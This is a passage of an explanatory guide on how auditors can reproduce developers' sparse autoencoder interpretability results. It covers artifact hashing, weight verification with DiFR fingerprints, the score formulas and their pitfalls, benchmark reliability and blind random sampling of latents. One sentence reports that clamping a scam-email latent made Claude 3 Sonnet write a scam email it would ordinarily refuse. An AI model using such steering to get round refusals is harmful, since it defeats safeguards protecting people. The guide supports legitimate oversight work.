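# How an auditor can reproduce a developer's sparse dictionary results

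## What developers claim about sparse dictionaries and what an auditor needs to check it

A sparse dictionary is a large set of directions, learned from data, that interpretability researchers use to break a neural network's internal activity into parts a person can describe. In a prominent example, Anthropic trained dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its production models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) reported that these dictionaries contained units for the Golden Gate Bridge, bugs in code and flattery, and that forcing such a unit to be active changed what the model wrote.

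Because Claude 3 Sonnet is a closed model, readers of the paper could browse the examples Anthropic published but could not run the model and look inside it. They had to take most of the results on trust. An auditor with access to the model and the dictionary can check more of the results, but how much more depends on exactly what the developer claimed and which materials it provides.

### Activations and why single neurons are hard to read

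A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model computes an activation for each token, which is a vector, or long list of numbers.

Reading an activation one number at a time mostly fails, because a neuron (a single computing unit whose output is one number) usually doesn't stand for one thing. Templeton and colleagues looked through a random sample of 50 neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet and found that a typical neuron was active in several unrelated contexts.

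The usual explanation combines two hypotheses. The linear representation hypothesis is that a network represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations, which need not line up with any one neuron. The superposition hypothesis is that a network can represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions, by using directions that are almost at right angles.

Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers, and it represents bridges as the direction (0.6, 0.8), French text as (0.8, −0.6), computer code as (−0.6, −0.8) and dates as (−0.8, 0.6). The first number goes up for both bridges and French, so nobody can tell from that number alone which of the two is present. Four concepts fit into two numbers only because a token seldom involves both bridges and code, which would cancel to zero at equal strength. Real activations have far more numbers, which leaves room for many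 directions that interfere only slightly. Templeton and colleagues find this picture persuasive and useful, but concede that researchers have not tested it much.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If concepts are directions, the task is to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train for this purpose on a large collection of activations from one layer. It has two steps:

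z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the activation. The encoder multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights, W_enc, adds a learned offset, b_enc, and applies σ, a function that sets low values to zero. Templeton and colleagues used the simplest common choice, ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The result, z, has one entry for each latent (a unit of the dictionary). The decoder multiplies each entry of z by that latent's decoder direction, a column of W_dec, and sums the products. Adding a final offset, b_dec, gives x̂, the rebuilt activation. The error term, x − x̂, is the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to rebuild.

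The two-number model needs four latents. The four directions given above are both the rows of W_enc and the columns of W_dec. Every entry of b_enc is −0.5, and b_dec is zero. A token that is strongly about bridges (strength 5) and slightly French (strength 2) has the activation x = (4.6, 2.8).

- Multiplying by W_enc gives 5, 2, −5 and −2.
- Adding the offset gives 4.5, 1.5, −5.5 and −2.5, and ReLU turns this into z = (4.5, 1.5, 0, 0).
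- The decoder computes 4.5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1.5 × (0.8, −0.6), so x̂ = (3.9, 2.7).
- The error term is (0.7, 0.1).

We can read z directly as bridges, some French, no code and no dates, whereas neither number in the activation meant anything alone. Two latents are active on this token, and averaging that count over many tokens gives the dictionary's L0. Both strengths came out half a unit too low, which is a common flaw. Templeton and colleagues report a similar underestimate, known as shrinkage, as a weakness of their training method.

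Nobody writes the directions in by hand. Training adjusts the weights and offsets to make the following quantity small on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

The left-hand term penalises errors in rebuilding the activation. The sum penalises latent activity, where dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i and λ is the penalty's weight, which Templeton and colleagues set to 5. The sum includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because training could otherwise shrink every zᵢ and lengthen every direction to match, which would reduce the penalty without changing the rebuilt activation.

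This formula rewards accurate and sparse rebuilding but has no term for human meaning, and Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that it is only a proxy for what they want. Their paper calls the units themselves "features", but an auditor should use "latent" for the unit and "feature" for the concept that somebody says it stands for. For example, latent 31,164,353 of Anthropic's largest dictionary exists as a matter of arithmetic, but the claim that it stands for the Golden Gate Bridge could be wrong.

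Transcoders predict a layer's output from its input, and crosscoders cover several layers or models at once. Both are variants of the same design, and the same checks apply to them with small changes.

### Four kinds of claim in one paper

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. They make four kinds of claims: scores for the whole dictionary, the share of latents that are interpretable, the meaning of a named feature, and the causal effect of a feature. An auditor needs different evidence to check each kind, and a dictionary can do well on one and badly on another.

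**Scores for the whole dictionary.** In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the rebuilt activations captured at least 65% of the variance of the originals. Up to 35% of the variance could therefore be in the error term, which no latent describes. *Scaling Monosemanticity* also reports dead latents, which were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. They made up roughly 2% of the smallest dictionary, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest, so the dictionary of "34 million features" had about 12 million working ones. It was also incomplete, since Claude 3 Sonnet lists all the London boroughs when asked, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them.

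**The share of latents that are interpretable.** Templeton and colleagues deliberately searched for the latents that became the paper's memorable examples. To assess the rest, they drew 100 latents and 100 neurons at random, had another Anthropic model, Claude 3 Opus, write an explanation of each, and measured how well Opus could then predict activations on held-out text. Its predictions were significantly better for latents on average. The paper gives no percentage of latents that count as interpretable, and many could be unreadable despite the better average.

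The paper gives richer but more selective evidence for what a named feature means. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Opus graded about 1,000 activating texts against a rubric, and the texts with the strongest activations all matched the description. Some texts with weaker activations were about other San Francisco landmarks or similar bridges. The paper says the researchers picked this feature and three others because they were straightforward to interpret. The graded texts came from the dictionary's training data.

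Those grades measure specificity, which is whether the concept is present when the latent is active. Sensitivity is the converse, whether the latent is active when the concept is present, and Templeton and colleagues say they had more trouble measuring it. As a basic check, they took the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, and this latent had the highest average activation of any latent on every sentence. That result is encouraging, but a few encyclopaedia sentences are a small test for a claim about a concept.

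Their work on a latent for code errors shows how testing can narrow or widen such a claim. They first saw it active on a misspelt variable name in Python. It was active on similar bugs in two other languages, which ruled out a Python-only reading, and inactive on typing errors in English prose, which ruled out typos in general. It was also active on division by zero, so "typos in code" was too narrow. They concluded that it responds to a broad variety of errors in code, but added that they had not shown that it responds to all of them.

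**The causal effect of a feature.** The researchers point out that a latent could be reliably active on a concept and still have no effect on what the model writes. To test for an effect, they ran steering experiments, in which they clamped a latent to a chosen value while the model generated text. When they clamped the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its highest observed activation, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. When they clamped on a latent for scam emails, the model could produce a scam email that it would ordinarily refuse to write.

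Templeton and colleagues also ran ablations, setting a latent to zero and measuring the change. One prompt asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The five latents whose removal most affected the answer "Sacramento", relative to "Albany", were those labelled Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. They call this example somewhat cherry-picked.

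Their data show that an auditor who has confirmed what a latent is active on has learned rather little about what it does. On the two prompts for which they ablated every active latent, the correlation between how active a latent was and how much its removal mattered was only 0.12. The Lakers latent, one of the five whose removal mattered most, ranked 70th by activation.

### Reproduction and replication

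*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides the audit of a leading AI developer into verification, in which outsiders rigorously check what the developer claims about safety and security, and evaluation, in which they compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. Both depend on deep, secure access to information that is not public. Checking a dictionary is part of verification. A statement about a latent becomes a safety claim when a developer uses it in a safety argument, for example by reporting that a latent for deception stayed inactive throughout testing. Templeton and colleagues did not make such an argument, and wrote that their work does not show any of their features to be useful for safety.

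Verification can mean reproduction or replication. Reproduction means running the developer's procedure on the developer's artifacts to see whether it gives the reported result. Replication means testing the same claim with new data, new prompts or a newly trained dictionary.

Reproducing a result is a good way to find errors. If a developer reports 65% explained variance and the auditor gets 50% with the same dictionary and texts, somebody has made a mistake. The auditor may have scaled the activations differently, for example, but the two sides can resolve the discrepancy by tracing it to a line of code.

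Selective reporting is harder to catch, because faithfully rerunning a selected result only reproduces it. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues compared steering through latents with a simpler method, which takes the difference between the average activations on a few texts with a concept and a few without, and steers along it. The simpler method worked about equally well in two of seven cases and gave no useful steering in the other five, but all seven were cases where steering through a latent had already succeeded. The researchers say so, and they did not present the comparison as rigorous. An auditor who reran all seven would presumably get the same tally and still not know how the methods compare on concepts picked without regard to success. The auditor would need the full list of what the developer tried, or a fresh random draw, to find out.

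By replicating a developer's results on new data, an auditor can find claims that hold only on the data the developer tested. Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet are an obvious candidate, since their training data contained none of the human-and-assistant dialogue that the model handles in use. Scores and labels obtained on web text might not carry over to dialogue. They might also carry over better than expected, since several latents were active on images of their concept even though Anthropic trained the dictionaries only on text.

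A failed replication is more ambiguous than a failed reproduction because the developer can always reply that the new prompts tested a slightly different claim, and will sometimes be right. The auditor can address this by writing down the claim and the test before running anything. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should be free to define their own metrics and criteria rather than only validate the approach a company has chosen, which implies that reproduction alone is not enough.

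### What the auditor needs in hand

Every check depends on materials that the developer controls, and a missing item puts particular claims out of reach.

| Material | What the auditor cannot check without it |
|---|---|
| Model weights, or a way to read and change activations at the right layer | Any of the four kinds of claim. With permission to read activations but not change them, causal effects stay uncheckable. |
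| The dictionary: encoder, decoder and offsets | Any claim about this particular dictionary. The auditor could train another, but would then be testing whether the method works. |
| Code, including how the developer scaled activations and which tokens it left out | The scores for the whole dictionary. A mismatch could come from either side. |
| Evaluation data, and a record of the training data | Reproduction of the scores, and whether texts used to test a named feature are really held out. |
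| Labels, with the instructions that produced them | The reported share of interpretable latents, and the meaning of a named feature as the developer stated it. |
| Prompts, clamping values and generation settings | The reported causal effects. |
| The rule by which the developer chose its examples | Whether published features and steering results are typical or picked, and so whether they support any general claim. |
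| Compute | Claims that depend on a retrained dictionary or on scoring very many latents. |

The table includes clamping values because steering results depend on them. Templeton and colleagues found that the strength needed for an interesting effect differed from latent to latent. They typically tried values between −10 and 10 times the observed maximum, and extreme values produced nonsense. A published steering result comes from one setting out of several, so an auditor who doesn't know the setting may miss a real effect or, by trying enough settings, produce an impressive one.

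The item a developer is most likely to lack is the rule for selecting published examples, because researchers seldom record everything they looked at and dropped during exploratory work. If no rule exists, the auditor should treat the published examples only as proof that such latents exist, and draw a new sample to test any broader claim.

An auditor can easily underestimate the compute needed to reproduce a large dictionary. The encoder and decoder each have one weight for every pair of a latent and an activation entry. If activations had 4,096 entries, a dictionary of 34 million latents would contain about 275 billion weights. The actual number for Claude 3 Sonnet is not known outside Anthropic, which withheld the model's size and left the units off some plots for safety and competitive reasons.

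Outside evaluators have usually had much less access than the table requires. For its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, listed access through a programming interface and the model's raw chain of thought, its written intermediate reasoning. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, announced closer arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes such assessments as giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documentation. The pilots offer less than that. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises six weeks with a handful of models and their raw chains of thought, and states that this is not comparable to employee-level access. OpenAI's announcement,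 as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, mentions model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights), source code, and training and evaluation data, depending on what each assessment needs. Of the four organisations, Goodfire is the one that will analyse model internals, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers, according to OpenAI's text as quoted in the newsletter thezvi. Goodfire's work comes closest to the access a dictionary audit requires, because an auditor needs a model's activations, and sending prompts to a checkpoint and reading the replies does not reveal them.

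## Confirming the artifacts and recomputing the reported scores

An auditor should begin by recomputing the scores for the whole dictionary, because a mistake in the files or settings would spoil every later check. Two people can run the same dictionary on the same texts and correctly calculate explained variances of 70% and 99.7%, because one of them left out a single token (an example below gives the numbers). The auditor should therefore fix every setting, and decide how closely the scores must match, before seeing any result.

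### Files and settings

The auditor first computes a hash of every file, which is a short string calculated from the file's contents that changes if even one bit of the file changes. If the hashes match the developer's, both sides used the same weights, dictionary and texts. The match connects those files to a published claim only if the developer recorded its hashes when it ran the original experiments, not when it delivered the files.

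Next, the auditor confirms the exact model. Templeton and colleagues specify the 3.0 version of Claude 3 Sonnet, released on 4 March 2024, and say that it is the finetuned model, not the base model. The activations come from the residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its output) halfway through the model. The auditor needs to know the exact layer number and whether the developer read the activations before or after that layer added its output. The publication also uses a simplified tokenizer, so the auditor would have to ask for the real one. If the text splits into different tokens, the model computes different activations.

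Input scaling is easy to get wrong. Templeton and colleagues multiplied all activations by one constant, chosen so that their average squared length equals the number of entries in each activation. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) instead subtracted from each activation the mean of its entries and then rescaled it to length one. Their OpenAI paper, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, covers dictionaries for GPT-2 small and GPT-4.

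The two-number dictionary from the previous section shows what happens when an auditor applies the wrong scale. A token with bridge strength 5 and French strength 2 activated both latents. If the auditor divides the activation by five, the strengths become 1 and 0.4. The encoder still subtracts 0.5 from each, so the French latent becomes inactive and the number of active latents drops from two to one.

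Developers also leave some tokens out. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) presents the open dictionaries released for Google's Gemma 2 models, and *Llama Scope* (2024) describes a similar suite for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that both suites exclude the special tokens that mark the start of a text, its end and any padding. It also notes that Qwen Scope, a suite for Alibaba's Qwen models, filters out activations with a large norm (length) but doesn't give the exact threshold. An auditor reproducing a Qwen Scope score therefore has to guess which tokens to include.

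The remaining settings are the numerical precision (how many bits are used for each number) and the versions of the software libraries. The auditor also has to choose a tolerance, which requires knowing how much two correct runs can differ.

### Checking that the weights belong to the right model

A developer could hand over the wrong checkpoint by accident, or supply a better-behaved one on purpose. To test for this, the auditor writes new prompts, runs them through both the supplied weights and the system the claim is about, and compares the probabilities each assigns to possible next tokens. If the system returns only text, the auditor has to compare the generated tokens instead.

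An auditor who demanded identical outputs would fail honest developers. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the total. A machine that keeps three significant digits computes 1000 + 4 as 1000, and adding another 4 leaves it at 1000. If the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 1008 and rounds to 1010. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, explain that the order inside a language model depends on the hardware, the software, and how many other requests the server is processing at once. They cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt through a Qwen model produced 80 different texts, even though the model always chose its most probable token. Specialised software can remove this variation, but only while the model, the implementation and the device stay fixed.

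DiFR, short for divergence from reference, is their method for telling rounding from a real discrepancy. A model gives every candidate token a score. A common way to sample is to add random noise to the scores and take the highest total. If both sides use the same random seed, they add the same noise, and only differences in the underlying computation can make them choose different tokens. The verifier then proceeds as follows:

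- Feed the whole text, prompt and reply, through a trusted copy of the model.
- At each position, subtract the noisy score of the token the provider reported from the noisy score of the token the trusted copy prefers. The result is zero when the two tokens agree.
- Average the results over many tokens and compare the average with a threshold, set beforehand from runs known to be correct.

More than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the seed was shared. With 300 tokens of output, Karvonen and colleagues could detect almost perfectly when a provider had secretly compressed the model's weights to 4 bits.

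If the developer can't share a seed, the auditor can use cross-entropy instead, which measures how unlikely the reported tokens are, on average, under the trusted copy. The researchers estimate that this takes five to ten times as many samples to detect some deviations. The test is also easy to fool. When they adjusted the sampling temperature (the setting that controls randomness) of a compressed model until its average cross-entropy matched the original's, detection fell to nearly chance. An auditor who suspects more than an honest mistake should insist on the seed, or ask for replies at temperature zero, where sampling isn't random and no seed is needed.

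Comparing activations is much faster than comparing tokens. The provider multiplies an activation by a random matrix to compress it into a few numbers, known as a fingerprint. The verifier does the same with its own copy of the activation and measures the distance between the two fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues detected 4-bit weights this way from two tokens. An earlier scheme, *TOPLOC* (2025), reports 100% accuracy in its own experiments at detecting a changed model, prompt or precision, although Karvonen and colleagues write that its single threshold misses small deviations such as compressed weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that in all such schemes, a matching fingerprint doesn't prove that the model generated the text. This hardly matters for a dictionary audit, because the claims concern the activations a text produces, whoever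 wrote it.

Ordinary customers can't run these tests on a closed model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) observes that the tests work when the verifier has the weights, the full context and the seed, and that a customer has none of the three. An auditor with the weights still needs the full context. If the deployed system adds a hidden system prompt to every request, the right weights will look wrong until the auditor adds that prompt too.

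To set a tolerance, Karvonen and colleagues recommend collecting scores from every acceptable setup, then flagging only scores outside the range of those results. However, a wide range can hide real differences. When they pooled several types of hardware for one Qwen model, they could no longer use their usual average to distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from the correct 1.0, although they could when both sides used the same hardware. They also found that Hugging Face's widely used implementation of that model differed from their reference by about as much as deliberately reducing the precision of the model's cache did. An auditor will probably read activations through research software, while customers get replies from a fast commercial serving engine. Measuring the gap between the two on a known model first would reduce the risk of blaming the weights for a difference between programs.

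### Scores for sparsity and reconstruction

With the right files in place, the auditor can recompute the scores. Suppose the test texts contain N tokens, and token t has activation x_t, rebuilt activation x̂_t and latent values z_i(t). The simplest score is L0, the average number of active latents:

L0 = (1/N) Σ_t (number of latents i with z_i(t) > 0)

The share of dead latents is the fraction of the dictionary's latents that are inactive on all N tokens, so it depends heavily on N. Gao and colleagues adopted Templeton and colleagues' sample of 10 million tokens and counted 7% of the latents in their largest dictionary as dead. If a latent is active on one token in 20 million and its activations are independent, it has a 61% chance of being counted as dead in a sample of 10 million tokens but less than a 1% chance in a sample of 100 million. An auditor who uses a bigger sample will therefore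 find fewer dead latents even if the developer counted correctly.

The mean squared error measures how far the rebuilt activations are from the originals:

MSE = (1/N) Σ_t ‖x_t − x̂_t‖²

For the two-number activation (4.6, 2.8), which the dictionary rebuilt as (3.9, 2.7), the squared error is 0.49 + 0.01 = 0.50. Some software also divides by the number of entries, which would give 0.25. The raw number means little in either form because it depends on the scale of the activations. Gao and colleagues therefore divide it by the error from always guessing the mean activation, x̄. Subtracting that ratio from one gives the explained variance:

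EV = 1 − Σ_t ‖x_t − x̂_t‖² / Σ_t ‖x_t − x̄‖²

Some papers use a different formula for explained variance. *Llama Scope* divides by ‖x‖² without subtracting the mean. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) reports unexplained variance as Var(x − x̂)/Var(x), which, if Var has its usual meaning, ignores any error that is the same on every token. An example with two tokens, whose activations have a single entry with values 9 and 11, shows how far these formulas can diverge.

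| Rebuilt values | Mean subtracted | Mean not subtracted | One minus Var(x − x̂)/Var(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 (always the average) | 0% | 99% | 0% |
| 10 and 12 (always one too high) | 0% | 99% | 100% |

The auditor needs the developer's code because "explained variance" can refer to more than one formula. If the formula doesn't subtract the mean, a dictionary that returns the same value for every token can score 99%, even though it captures nothing about how the tokens differ. Real dictionaries are better than this, and the formulas usually give closer scores for them.

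### Scores for the model's predictions

A model may rely heavily on part of an activation that contributes little to the activation's variance, so researchers also measure how much worse the model predicts text when the rebuilt activations replace the originals at one layer. They use the next-token loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss is better. The clean loss is the untouched model's loss, and the spliced loss is the loss after the replacement.

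*Llama Scope* reports the difference between the two. Many other papers report loss recovered, which compares the damage done by the dictionary with the damage from removing the layer's activation altogether:

loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_spliced) / (L_ablated − L_clean)

Suppose the clean loss is 2.00 and the spliced loss is 2.20. When the developer removes the activation by setting it to zero, the loss rises to 8.00. The dictionary has then recovered (8.00 − 2.20)/(8.00 − 2.00) = 5.80/6.00, or 96.7%. Another researcher might replace the activation with its average value instead, which is less destructive. The loss might then rise only to 5.00, making the score 2.80/3.00, or 93.3%, even though the dictionary and the damage to the model are the same. The 0.20 increase in loss means the geometric mean probability of the correct next token falls by about 18%, which is hard to guess from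 a score of 96.7%.

Gao and colleagues criticised the zero baseline in 2024 because setting the residual stream to zero ruins a model's predictions so thoroughly that even a poor dictionary gets a high score. They proposed measuring how much pretraining compute it would take to train a model with the same loss as the model with the dictionary spliced in. Their 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss against the zero baseline. By the compute measure, GPT-4 with the dictionary spliced in predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

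The compute figure sounds much worse because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If every tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.20, a model using the dictionary with a spliced loss of 2.20 would also do only as well as one trained with 90% less compute. This measure is easier to grasp than a percentage of loss recovered, but it requires a curve of loss against compute for models of the same family, which developers have for their own models but seldom publish. An auditor who can't get one should report the clean, spliced and ablated losses separately, so that readers can calculate whichever ratio they prefer.

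Loss recovered also does little to distinguish dictionaries when its values are high. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B trained on different amounts of data. One trained on 5 million randomly chosen tokens scored 0.995, and one trained on 500 million scored 0.997. Both had more than 1,500 latents active per token, far more than most published dictionaries, which probably helps explain their high scores.

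### Choices that move the scores

Even when the formulas are settled, the score depends on which tokens are included. The token that marks the start of a text often has an enormous activation, which can distort any score based on squared error. Suppose a text has 99 ordinary tokens, each with a squared distance of 100 from the mean and a squared error of 30. The start token has a squared distance of 1,000,000 and a squared error of 100. Without the start token, the explained variance is 70%. With it, the total error is 3,070 out of 1,009,900, so the explained variance is 99.7%. If the auditor instead calculates explained variance for each token and averages the results, the start token counts no more than any other and the answer is 70.3%. If a report gives only the percentage, the auditor can't tell which of these three calculations produced it.

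The texts and their length also matter. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a widely used set of tests for dictionaries, calculates loss recovered on 3,200 passages of 128 tokens (about 410,000 tokens in total) from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Karvonen and colleagues trained their own dictionaries on a different collection, The Pile, in passages of 1,024 tokens. *Llama Scope* uses 50 million held-out tokens from the same distribution as its training data, and Gao and colleagues used passages of only 64 tokens. All of these choices are acceptable, but there is no reason to expect the same dictionary to score the same under each.

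Karvonen and colleagues normalised activations while training SAEBench's dictionaries, then folded the scaling constant into the dictionaries' weights so that users could feed in unnormalised activations. An auditor who read that training used normalised activations, and so normalised the inputs, would apply the scaling twice and get the wrong result.

For these reasons, the auditor should compute every score twice, starting with the developer's own texts. If a score on those texts falls outside the tolerance, the files or settings differ. The auditor and developer can find the difference by comparing their results for a single token's activation, then its latent values, then its reconstructed activation. The fault lies at the first step where their results differ. If every step matches, they probably averaged differently or used a different set of tokens.

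The second run uses texts the auditor chose in advance, preferably of the kind the developer's claim is about. For Anthropic's dictionaries, these could be conversations. If explained variance fell from 65% on web text to 50% on conversations, half of the variance in conversations would lie in the error term. That would be a serious limitation if the developer intends to monitor conversations with the dictionary, but it wouldn't mean that the developer had misreported anything. Before drawing conclusions from a small fall, the auditor should check how much the score varies between random selections of documents. Selecting individual tokens instead of whole documents would understate the variation because tokens from one document tend to resemble each other.

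### Benchmark scores and how far to trust them

A developer may also report benchmark scores, which are meant to show whether a dictionary is useful as well as accurate. SAEBench has eight measures. Loss recovered is one, and another is based on automated interpretation, the describe-and-predict method that Templeton and colleagues used on their random sample of latents. Most of the rest test whether a few latents capture a known concept:

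- **Sparse probing** trains a simple classifier on the few latents that best distinguish, say, French text from other text, and measures its accuracy. A later version, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets in place of five.
- **RAVEL** changes latents to alter one fact while leaving others alone, for example making the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse two attributes, such as profession and gender. It sets the latents most associated with gender to zero and measures whether the classifier gets better at recognising professions.
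- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** sets the latents for one class to zero and measures whether only the classifier for that class suffers.

Karvonen and colleagues found that better reconstruction didn't reliably bring better results on the other measures. The Matryoshka dictionary, which nests smaller dictionaries inside a larger one, did slightly worse on reconstruction but much better at separating concepts. This is a good reason to use several benchmarks, provided they are reliable.

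*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examines six of these benchmarks and reports unfavorable results. Chanin also co-wrote SAEBench.

He began by running each benchmark five times on one fixed Gemma Scope dictionary with about 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed. Since the dictionary never changed, all of the variation was noise. From the standard deviation s of the five scores he calculated the smallest difference between two single runs that is unlikely to be chance:

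smallest reliable difference = 2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s

The √2 accounts for noise in both runs, and 2.776 is the usual 95% cut-off when s is estimated from only five runs.

| Benchmark score | Average of five runs | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, "disentangle" score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
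| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.086 |

Chanin meant these thresholds for comparing two dictionaries, but they also suit an auditor, since a developer's run and an auditor's run of the same dictionary are likewise two single runs. If the developer reported 0.75 on sparse probing and the auditor gets 0.73, the gap is not evidence of a discrepancy, but the same gap on sae-probes would need an explanation. About one in 20 comparisons will exceed a 95% threshold by chance, so one mismatch in a long list is unremarkable. The noise also differs between dictionaries, by up to a factor of two in Chanin's tests, and he advises recalculating s for the dictionary in question.

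Chanin also gives a small example of a successful reproduction. He compared nine of his average scores for a Gemma Scope dictionary with about 16,000 latents to the results SAEBench had published. Eight were within 0.012, and his score for SCR with 500 latents was 0.042 lower. Three of the nine differences exceed one standard deviation in his own tables, although he describes them all as well within it. All nine are still smaller than the smallest reliable difference, so the scores match. The RAVEL benchmark crashed until Chanin patched it, because a newer version of a standard library returned a layer's output in a different form.

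A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. Chanin trained four dictionaries of two designs on 1.5 billion tokens each and tested them at 28 points during training. SCR and TPP scores with 500 latents got worse as training went on, which would imply that less training makes a better dictionary. At SCR's standard setting of 10 latents, the score still fell for two of the four dictionaries.

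Chanin then tried a harder comparison between four variants of the Matryoshka design, each trained from three random seeds. This is closer to what developers do when they claim a modest improvement. Only seven of 34 scores varied enough between variants, relative to the noise, to separate them reliably. Four were basic measures such as explained variance and the share of latents still alive, and the other three were RAVEL's disentangle score and two versions of sae-probes. Spliced loss was not among the seven. On nine scores, a different variant came out best with each of the three seeds, although he notes that this could easily happen by chance.

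Chanin tested whether the benchmarks track real quality by training 35 dictionaries on artificial activations, which he built by adding together directions from a list of 16,384. Because he knew the true directions, he could measure how closely each dictionary had recovered them and check whether the benchmarks ranked the dictionaries in the same order. He expressed the agreement as a rank correlation, where 1 means identical order, 0 means no relation and −1 means reverse order.

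Sparse probing with 16 latents did fairly well, with a correlation with true quality between 0.49 and 0.87, depending on the kind of concept. However, nearly all the dictionaries scored above 0.99 on the simplest probing tasks, so the benchmark could hardly separate good dictionaries from better ones. TPP's correlation was about zero at its standard setting. SCR's was 0.65 at its standard setting but −0.64 with 500 latents. Even at the standard setting, SCR ranked a perfect dictionary, made from the true directions, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends against using SCR or TPP to evaluate dictionaries.

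The artificial data are much simpler than a language model, and they can't be used to test RAVEL or automated interpretation, which both need real language. Still, if a benchmark gives a lower score to a perfect dictionary in an easy case, there seems little reason to trust it in a difficult one. If a developer's claim rests on SCR or TPP, the auditor gains little by reproducing the score.

In another experiment, Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope dictionary, so that each latent was active on the same tokens as before but added some other latent's direction to the rebuilt activation. The sparse probing score went from 0.858 to 0.857, and the sae-probes and automated interpretation scores didn't change. These three benchmarks use only the encoder. The score on RAVEL, which uses the decoder, fell from 0.697 to 0.290. An auditor who has matched a developer's probing and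 interpretation scores has therefore not yet tested the decoder directions that the developer would use for steering.

### Matching scores and the meaning of latents

If the recomputed scores match, the auditor has good evidence that the developer supplied the right files and did the arithmetic correctly. All the later checks depend on this. A match is not evidence that the labels are right, because the formulas for L0, explained variance and loss recovered don't use the labels. If somebody shuffled all the labels in Anthropic's dictionary, so that the Golden Gate Bridge latent carried the label for scam emails, all three scores would be exactly the same.

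A dictionary can have excellent scores even if its latents have no meaning to label. Gao and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues describe the extreme case of an unlimited dictionary with a separate latent for every possible activation. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent per token, but would reveal nothing about how the model represents concepts. Real dictionaries are far from that extreme, but they can still have high explained variance while recovering the true features poorly. The auditor therefore has to examine the latents themselves to learn whether they mean what the developer says.

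## Scoring a random sample of latents

Most of a dictionary's latents can be uninterpretable even if the developer correctly describes every latent it shows in a paper. Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has about 12 million working latents. If only one in a thousand stood for something a person could recognise, Anthropic would still have about 12,000 good examples to choose from, far more than a paper can show. Templeton and colleagues say they did not intend their showcased latents as a representative sample. To learn about the typical latent, an auditor has to draw latents at random, in a way that neither the auditor nor the developer can influence.

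### Drawing the sample

The steps have to happen in this order:

1. The developer freezes the dictionary and its labels, and the auditor hashes the files.
2. The auditor writes down the sample size, the scoring rules and the pass mark.
3. Only then does the auditor draw a random seed.
4. The auditor runs a fixed collection of texts through the model and lists the live latents, meaning those that are active at least once.
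5. The auditor sorts the live latents into strata (groups) by how often they are active, and uses the seed to draw some from each.
6. Raters score these latents without seeing the developer's labels.
7. When all the scores are in, the auditor uncovers the labels and compares them with what the raters found.

A developer that knew the random seed in advance could improve the labels of only the latents the auditor would draw. The auditor could also cheat by trying seeds until one gave an unflattering sample. Both problems are avoided if the seed comes from something neither side controls, such as the winning numbers of a public lottery on an agreed date. Every latent drawn stays in the sample, even if it is awkward to score, because replacing the awkward ones would introduce selection bias.

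Raters should work blind, writing their own description of each latent before seeing the developer's, because a label strongly influences what they notice. Someone who has just read the label "deception" tends to find some deception in almost any conversation.

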